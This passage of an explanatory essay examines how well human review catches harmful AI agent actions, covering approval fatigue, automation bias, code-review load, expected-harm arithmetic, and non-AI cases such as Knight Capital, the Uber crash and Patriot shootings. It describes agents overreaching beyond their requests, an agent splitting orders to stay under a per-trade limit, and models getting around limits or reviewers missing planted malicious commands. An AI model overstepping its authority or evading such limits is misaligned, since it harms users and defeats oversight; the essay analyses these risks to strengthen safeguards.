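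Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. The group faced 245 overreach actions. Their rules blocked 31, let 15 through and turned the other 199 into requests. Participants approved 133 of those requests (67%), compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why people approved more under their own rules. Those who had chosen "never" didn't see the corresponding requests, so the people who did see them may already have been more permissive. This could explain at most part of the difference, because the group with its own rules also let more overreach through when all 245 actions are counted. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't reliably indicate how much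 protection they had.

Protection can also fail after a model catches the risky actions. In the automated review group, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks a risky command and usually leaves the agent to find another way, so people make fewer of these decisions. People who received ten requests were no more careful than people who received 18, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

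Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that had to approve or block each action, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also added participants to the group with its own rules after the initial random assignment. The original random sample gave a similar result, but it had only 16 people in that group.

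Even so, these participants caught a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so participants had frequent reason to stay alert. Each of Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one planted command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

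### Messages and medical notes

Research on AI-drafted messages has mostly measured how often people use the drafts, not how many errors they catch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York who could use AI drafts to answer patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. They may have spotted mistakes in the rest, or found it quicker to write their own replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no answer, which gave staff more to look through.

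*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. Clinicians therefore evidently read the drafts they use, but their edits don't necessarily correct errors. A doctor may soften the tone of a reply and leave the wrong dose in it. The drafts were also generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so reviewers have more to check.

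Medical notes provide something closer to a catch rate. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is roughly equivalent to catching 88% of them. Like the clerk who knows that an order was worth $1,200, the person checking such a note often has something to compare it with, in this case a recording or a memory of the appointment.

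Checking a note properly takes time. In simulations of newer systems that write the whole note, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each request. Clinicians also seem to find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements, because nothing draws attention to what is missing. For example, a drafted reply can be accurate in every sentence but leave out a warning to go to hospital.

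### Code changes and growing queues

Errors in code should be among the easiest for reviewers to catch, because they can compare the old lines with the new ones, run the program and ask questions. The studies of AI-written code described here measure how much review happens, so they do not show what share of defects reviewers catch.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of code changes they completed, using AI. They reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose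 from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of proposed code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Coverage therefore fell by 21 percentage points, almost entirely in reviews where someone wrote a comment. A silent approval may follow careful reading, so the figures don't show exactly how much scrutiny was lost. If reviewers who comment catch 60% of errors and those who approve silently catch none, the catch rate would have fallen from 23% to 13%. Since there were 3.1 times as many changes, about 3.5 times as many errors would get past human review if the model and the programmers made errors at the same rate per change as before.

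The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix to the same project than with a new feature. Automated review may now catch much of what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much. The researchers also caution that these measures miss service failures, code that will be hard to maintain and defects nobody has noticed yet.

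People did examine some AI-written changes more closely. At the same company, people left about 9% more comments on these changes than on comparable ones. The changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes receive no review. The average effort per reviewed change can therefore rise even as a smaller share of changes is reviewed.

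*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs back to the completed changes that introduced them. Agents' changes introduced bugs less often than people's in every period, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. These changes had already passed whatever review the projects required. The result could reflect good code, good review or a tendency to give agents safer tasks, so it can't be used to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

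*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers at a large software company said their work had changed. The researchers interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the 322 people who answered questions about their role, 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because automated review had already cleared up many small faults. But a reviewer thinking about design could overlook a small fault like the wrong refund limit.

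Developers also described large changes that their authors hadn't checked properly, which tired reviewers and led to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with review didn't report less difficulty keeping up, but this is only a correlation, and those with the longest queues may be the most likely to use it. The strategies developers found most useful included giving reviewers more time and support, and having authors check changes before submitting them.

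### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest reason reviewers miss errors is the number of requests they have to review. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

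This decline in attention is often called *approval fatigue*. It can be sensible when nearly every request is harmless. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges. This is a good use of limited attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. Because these answers are self-reported, respondents may overestimate how carefully they read.

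A second cause is that requests often show a command but not its effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to. They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen; some cases were in both groups. These numbers can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because people rarely report the times when review works.

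One example is a request from OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The user sees a line of code that checks whether the file exists, edits it and then searches it for both the old and new words. Someone who doesn't know the notation can't easily tell that only one word will change. The request also offers to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who accepts to avoid reading more such lines gives up the chance to review far more important edits.

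Sometimes even an expert can't tell from reading a command what it will do. In another example, an agent asks to build a program using a standard command. One of the program's outside packages contains malicious code that reads the user's private login key during the build. The user couldn't find the problem by studying the command, because the code is in the package.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lists the files an agent has changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. It also requires the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a disclosure. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent left the changes in place because they looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them before they took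 effect. The user still has to read the list of changed files, but that is much easier than reviewing the commands that changed them.

A third cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 breast X-rays. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

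| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that looked only at those cases could conclude that its least experienced staff were good reviewers, although they corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions. The experiment used a higher error rate than a hospital would probably accept, and the suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product. If errors were rarer, readers would have less reason to doubt a suggestion, so the problem could be worse in practice.

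People may also lose the skills they need for review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It draws on the *irony of automation*, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene.

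A programmer who used to write code that issues refunds would know where the refund limit was set and why. After a year of approving an agent's changes, the same programmer may have to work this out for each review. Beginners may never learn it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half the respondents said code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to program, while 28% disagreed.

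Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts that experienced developers take when they supervise agents. Some trust the agent's plan to describe what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the mistake. The refund code could pass every test if none of them included a refund between $50 and $500.

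Their position paper combines research on AI with older work on aviation and other automated systems. The evidence for automation bias is strong, but there is much less evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills over several years, since such agents haven't been in wide use for long. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell within a single session, so a gradual loss of skill can't have caused the drop.

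### Asking about fewer actions

If reviewers tire, a system might be safer when it asks them about fewer actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored this idea in a simulation. Turan labelled 125 actions a coding agent might propose, rating 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. The simulated system asked a reviewer about every action whose score reached a chosen threshold and let the others go ahead.

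The reviewer in the simulation was a formula, not a person:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

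| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking a reviewer to approve every action is less safe than asking selectively, because too many requests exhaust the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions that a fresh reviewer would have caught. Asking too rarely is also unsafe, because dangerous actions go ahead without review.

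This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If C were 125 or more, the simulated reviewer would never tire, and asking about all 125 actions would stop every dangerous one. If the catch rate were low but constant, extra requests would take time but otherwise could only help. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but doesn't show that they do. Its figures of 64% and 72% aren't recommendations for a real company.

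Anthropic's experiment supports the general idea that people get worse as requests accumulate, but its testers started at about 17% instead of 100%. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread. A reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the agent asks about everything, the reviewer catches an average of 1.1 of the ten:

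5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.1

If the agent asks only about the 50 actions that look riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 8 × 0.17 = 1.36 of them on average. That is a little better than when the agent asks about everything, but more than eight dangerous actions still get through. If the selection includes only six dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 1.02, slightly worse than when the agent asks about everything. So a company needs a good way of choosing what the agent asks about, but better choices alone won't make up for a reviewer who catches so little.

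People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but any measured catch rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

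### What it costs to remove review

Under the harm formula, removing review multiplies expected harm by 1 ÷ (1 − c), where c is the catch rate. To keep expected harm the same, the model must reduce its rate of harmful errors by the same factor. The table gives this factor for the measured catch rates.

| Who reviews what | Catch rate | Increase in the alignment burden if this review ends |
|---|---|---|
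| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 1.05 times |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Very experienced radiologists, given wrong suggestions | 45.5% | 1.8 times |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% | 2.5 times |
| People correcting speech-recognition notes | About 88% | About 8 times |
| Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the testers' commands | 89% | 9 times |

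These rates come from different tasks with different kinds of error, so they don't rank the reviewers by ability. But they show how much the value of a review depends on its catch rate. If reviewers at the company in the worked example caught only 13.6% of harmful outputs, its expected harm would be $1,728 a day, compared with $2,000 without reviewers.

A factor of 1.16 means that the company was already relying on the model for nearly all of its protection, perhaps without realising it. It doesn't mean that the model is safe enough to run without review. For every dangerous command that Anthropic's testers rejected, they approved about six others. A company that counted only the rejected commands would underestimate the total number of dangerous commands from its model by a factor of about seven.

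Replacing such reviewers is also different from removing them. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer let through 116 commands and the testers let through 910, so switching from people to the program would cut the harm from such commands by a factor of nearly eight. That estimate applies only to errors like those in the test. A program and a person could perform very differently on a command that is technically safe but goes against something the user said in a meeting.

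The figure of 1.16 also shouldn't be applied to careful review of plans or code changes. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests they think harder about plans, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily harmful. Reviewing a plan also involves one decision about a whole task, whereas reviewing commands may involve dozens, each with little context.

A diff, or list of changed lines, also shows what the agent has done. The reviewer sees the new limit of $500 beside the old one of $50, whichever commands produced it, and can run the new code before accepting it. This doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, and a reviewer with a long queue may approve a diff as quickly as a command. But if careful reviewers caught 60% of harmful changes, dropping their review would multiply the alignment burden by 2.5.

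A company with too little time for both kinds of review should therefore usually drop permission requests for single commands first. Suppose those requests catch 13.6% of errors and a later review of the diff catches 60% of the rest. Dropping the requests would then raise expected harm by 16%, compared with 150% for dropping the diff review. This calculation assumes that every error stays in the workspace until someone reads the diff. A command that deletes records from a live database takes effect before then, so the company still needs to stop it in advance.

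## Trades, vehicles, robots and weapons that act faster than people can review

People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to read an order and judge it. A company can sometimes make time by holding an action back, as with the ten-second hold on a share order. But a car can't stop steering while someone considers the next turn, and a trader who waits may lose the price. When nobody can review single actions in time, designers rely on four other safeguards:

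| Safeguard | When it works | What a person has reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved limits on size, speed, place or type | Before each action | The limits, but not the actions within them |
| Automatic checks that compare an action with other information | Before each action | The checking program, and perhaps its test results |
| Stop controls, such as an emergency button | After the first effects | Signs that something is going wrong |
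| Correction afterwards | After the action is complete | The action and whatever effects have come to light |

In the formula for expected harm, a limit mainly reduces H, the harm from one mistake. Automatic checks raise the catch rate, and stop controls reduce the number of harmful actions that follow the first one.

### Limits on share orders

Stock markets have the longest record of operating without review of each action. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires these brokers to have controls that systematically limit their financial risk. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable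 price or size, and apparent duplicates.

The rule requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify them, but it doesn't require anyone to look at an order before it goes out.

Different limits stop different mistakes. Suppose a firm lets its trading model buy at most 5,000 shares in one order and 20,000 in a day:

| Mistake | Limit of 5,000 per order | Limit of 20,000 per day |
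|---|---|---|
| One order for 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 | Blocks it | Lets it through |
| The same order for 1,000 shares, sent 100 times | Lets them all through | Blocks every order after the 20th |
| An order for 900 shares instead of 90 | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| An order for 1,000 shares in the wrong company | Lets it through | Lets it through |

An automatic check could catch all four by comparing each order with what the customer asked for. That works only if the request reaches the checking program correctly, so it wouldn't help if the model had misheard the customer.

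### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

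In July 2012 Knight Capital prepared SMARS, its automated order router, for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an unused function called Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

| Time in New York | Events |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the installation. |
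| August 1, 8:01 am | Orders for trading before the market opens trigger the first of 97 automatic emails to staff, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders that it has already completed. Senior staff see a large holding build up in one of the firm's accounts. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 am | Engineers look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg starts running on those too. |
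| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders. |

By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 of the stocks. It had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74, and had to buy those shares back. Popper (2012), reporting the next day, put the cost at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute.

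Knight's trading system averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so even someone who understood the problem instantly would have been hundreds of trades behind. Knight's monitoring program showed staff the firm's holdings only after the trades, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The holdings grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the limit had blocked further orders, and most of the shares went through that account, the system would have stopped within a second or two. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost a few hundred thousand dollars instead of $460 million.

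Knight did have an automatic limit, which kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It guarded against paying far too much for a share, but not against buying a reasonably priced share thousands of times. It also didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers tried to repair the software instead of disconnecting it. Their repair made things worse. A stop control is most useful when the company has decided beforehand who may use it and that person can do so without first finding the cause of the problem.

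Nobody could have reviewed the trades, but people had time to review the code change that caused them. Installation began five days before the failure, and the first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. Nobody reviewed the change in that time, and the SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident. Adding that check is much easier than slowing down the market.

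Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million over the August failure, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

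### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges have their own safeguards for errors that get past a broker's limits. Many were adopted after May 6, 2010, when the prices of a large number of US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* puts the total at 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

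The rules at the time let exchanges cancel trades in an event of this kind if the price was at least 10% away from the pre-crash price, but also let them choose a higher threshold. They chose 60% after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would be cancelled. If a share had been worth $100 before the crash, someone who sold it for $39 got it back, but someone who sold it for $45 did not. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), which approved stricter rules that September, describes the earlier rules and how exchanges applied them.

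The new rules set most thresholds in advance. If an event affected 20 or more securities, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. For five to 19 securities, the threshold was 10%. Exchanges generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting the error. SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro argued that traders could manage their risks better if they knew beforehand which trades would stand.

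Cancelling a trade is more like compensating for it than undoing it, because other people have usually acted on the trade by then. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $35 during a crash and immediately sells them elsewhere at $60. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver 1,000 shares they no longer have. Several firms raised this problem with the SEC and proposed correcting the price instead of cancelling the trade. Others wanted exchanges to reject orders at absurd prices so that there would be no such trades to cancel.

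Trading halts come closer to that. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in any share in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. A halt is an automatic stop control. It doesn't undo the trades that triggered it, but it gives people time to review the market before the next trade.

Halts and cancellations can work well when an error has an obvious effect on the price. Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* describes a mishandled order that drove one share from $90.24 to $0.01 in the last second of trading. No person could have intervened in time, but the exchanges cancelled every trade at $87.56 or below, about 3% under the starting price.

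Knight's failure was less obvious in most of the stocks it affected. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the trading. NPR reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price had moved at least 30% from the opening. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said afterwards that halts and clear cancellation rules had helped to limit the damage. These measures seem to have protected the market much more than Knight, which had to bear the cost of nearly all its trades.

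### Language models with brokerage accounts

In 2026 several brokers began letting customers trade through language-model agents. They differ on whether a person must approve each order, and at least one changed its policy within months.

When Interactive Brokers connected customers' accounts to Claude in June, the model could only prepare instructions. An approval gate held these in a separate tab until the client approved them. By October, the company was letting eligible clients authorise a connected model to watch more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submit trades that met the client's criteria (Interactive Brokers, 2026). *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that clients don't need to approve each of these orders.

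Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May. In September it offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. An agent trades from a separate account and can spend only the money in it. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can also limit how much it trades at a time and choose to confirm each transaction. According to Finder, approval is on by default. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the product.

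Customers can turn off approval for trades. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation. Robinhood notifies the customer after each trade and lets them disconnect the agent with one tap, but it also warns that agents' strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time (Robinhood, 2026). A customer who is asleep when the notification arrives cannot disconnect the agent until they wake up.

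Other firms set different limits. In October, Charles Schwab was testing a connection that bars the model from moving clients' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets agents trade and pay within limits that users set. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) adds that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority.

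Much of this trading is slow enough for people to review. One of Robinhood's examples is an instruction to buy $200 of Ford shares, which could wait a minute for approval. Another is a strategy that runs overnight, when the customer can't review trades because they're asleep. The agent could hold its proposed trades until morning, though it would miss some prices.

The separate account is the strongest of these safeguards because it limits the loss whatever the agent gets wrong. A customer who deposits $2,000 and lets the agent buy only ordinary shares, without borrowing, can lose at most $2,000. A limit on each trade is weaker because the agent can place several trades. If a customer with a $200 limit asks for $1,000 of shares, a helpful agent might place five $200 orders, and a mistaken agent could do the same.

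### Drivers who have to take over

A car that steers itself sends new commands to its wheels many times a second, so the person in the driver's seat can't review any of them. The driver can only watch the road and take over. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres for every second the driver needs to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from the automated system when there was no emergency. In some drives they only watched the road, and in others they read a magazine.

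| Measurement | Time to take over | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 76 metres |
| Median for drivers watching the road | 4.6 seconds | 127 metres |
| Median for drivers reading | 6.1 seconds | 168 metres |
| Slowest driver | 25.7 seconds | 715 metres |

People presumably respond faster in an emergency than they did in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but after taking the wheel they still need time to stop the car or steer it steadily. A car braking hard from 100 km/h travels roughly another 55 metres before it stops. In an earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 100 km/h travels about a kilometre in that time.

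All these times are measured from when the car signals the driver to take over. If the software has misread the road, it may never send that signal. The driver then has to notice the mistake from what the car does, after the output has already taken effect. Watching is therefore a stop control, not prior review, even when the driver is perfectly attentive. It can still prevent a crash, because a car that has begun to drift may take a second or two to hit anything.

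A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how little that may help in practice. A test car operated by Uber struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying what it had detected, so its prediction of where she would go kept changing. It hadn't been designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

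The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the human operator take control. In effect, this gave the operator one second to review the situation and act. But the operator had spent much of the journey looking away, was looking down at a phone before the crash, and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. Even an attentive operator would have had to react much faster than the average in the table.

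### Robots with a slow layer and a fast one

Robots controlled by language or vision models can also act too fast for people to review. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, takes about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a batch of movement commands, which the robot carries out at 50 a second. A technician could review the instruction "put the vial in the rack" but would not have time to review the commands that carry it out.

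Robot developers divide the work between layers that run at different speeds. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, one model plans the task and another turns each step into movement. The second can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. Google says the models assess whether an action is safe before taking it, while separate systems on the robot handle things like avoiding collisions. A person could, in principle, read and approve the plan while the faster systems enforce limits on the movement.

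Consider again the robot arm that moves 200 millimetres towards the glass vials instead of 20. At a modest 250 millimetres a second, the extra distance takes 0.72 seconds, which a technician with a hand on the stop button might just use. At one metre a second it takes 0.18 seconds, less than a person's reaction time. Three fixed limits could help:

- A position limit rejects any command that would bring the arm within, say, 50 millimetres of the rack. This prevents the accident if somebody has entered the rack's position and nobody has moved it since.
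- A speed limit near the rack gives the technician more time to react, and makes a collision less violent.
- A force limit stops the arm when it meets too much resistance. It protects a person's hand better than a thin glass vial, which may break before the limit applies.

None of these limits depends on what the model intended or why it made the mistake. They are also easy to test, since a technician can command the arm to enter the forbidden area and see whether it stops. But they don't prevent harm from movements that stay within the limits on position, speed and force, such as slowly pouring the wrong chemical into a flask. Only the slow layer, or a person who reads the plan, could detect that mistake, and only if the plan names the chemical correctly.

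A fast control layer isn't necessarily a safety layer. In January 2026 the American company Figure presented Helix 02, a control system for its humanoid robots. One part interprets the scene and the instructions, a second sets targets for the robot's joints 200 times a second, and a third adjusts its balance a thousand times a second. That third part is itself a trained neural network, so although it may well prevent falls, it doesn't give the same kind of assurance as a fixed limit that an engineer can read and test.

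### Weapons and the Patriot shootings

The difference between an approval gate and a veto is especially important in military systems, because nobody can undo a death. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command from weapons that select targets and fire while a person supervises and can override them. Diplomats are still negotiating rules for the second kind. The American Patriot missile system can work either way, and it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

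On March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

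The crew had a minute, which is long compared with the other review windows in this section, but they had little to review. They saw the system's classification, not the aircraft, so the output had low legibility. The inquiry also found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

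In the second case, on April 2, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported an incoming missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew could have stopped the launch, but they didn't realise that the time for doing so had started.

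The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in 2005. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and up to 60 Patriot units in the area, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two misclassifications killed three people in a few weeks, even though two in a million observations is an error rate of only 0.000002, a tenth of the strictest target in the earlier example of a company with no review and no way to undo mistakes.

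### Situations that the limits don't cover

When people can't review a system's actions, they review the limits on those actions instead. They can spend days or months on this, which is an advantage over approving commands every few seconds. But limits are harder to review, because the reviewer has to imagine all the cases in which the system might act under them, rather than judge a single order with its details in view.

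Knight, Uber and the Patriot's designers each failed to anticipate some situations. Knight designed its price cap on the assumption that a bad order would have a bad price, and Uber designed its software on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. The Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile were broad enough to include a Tornado jet coming in to land. In each case, much of the system worked as specified, but the specification was wrong for the situation.

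Limits designed to catch honest mistakes may also fail against a model that tries to get around them. A limit on the daily total is harder to evade than a limit on each order, and an account holding only $2,000 is harder still, provided the model can't transfer in more money or raise the limit itself. For the same reason, an engineer would want the robot's position limit to run on separate hardware that the model can't reprogram.

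The model's alignment matters less when the system can safely do nothing. A trading program can refuse any order that its rules don't clearly allow, and usually it only misses an opportunity. A slow robot arm can generally stop where it is. Designers of these systems need to foresee only the situations in which the system may act, not every dangerous one. But a car at 100 km/h can't simply switch off in its lane, and a missile battery that holds its fire may let a real missile through. Such systems have to choose correctly even in situations that nobody foresaw, so limits on their actions do much less to reduce the need for alignment.

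## Designs that reduce prior review in stages

In a design called *staged autonomy*, a company begins with a person reviewing every action and reduces that review as evidence accumulates that the system is reliable. Once the person no longer reviews everything, something else has to determine which actions still need review, such as a second program, a fixed rule or the agent itself.

### A learned blocker in video games

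An early experiment gave the job to a second program. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn Atari video games by trial and error without ever making one particular kind of mistake. Nothing in these games does real harm, so they declared one outcome in each a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result once the learned blocker took over |
|---|---|---|
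| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
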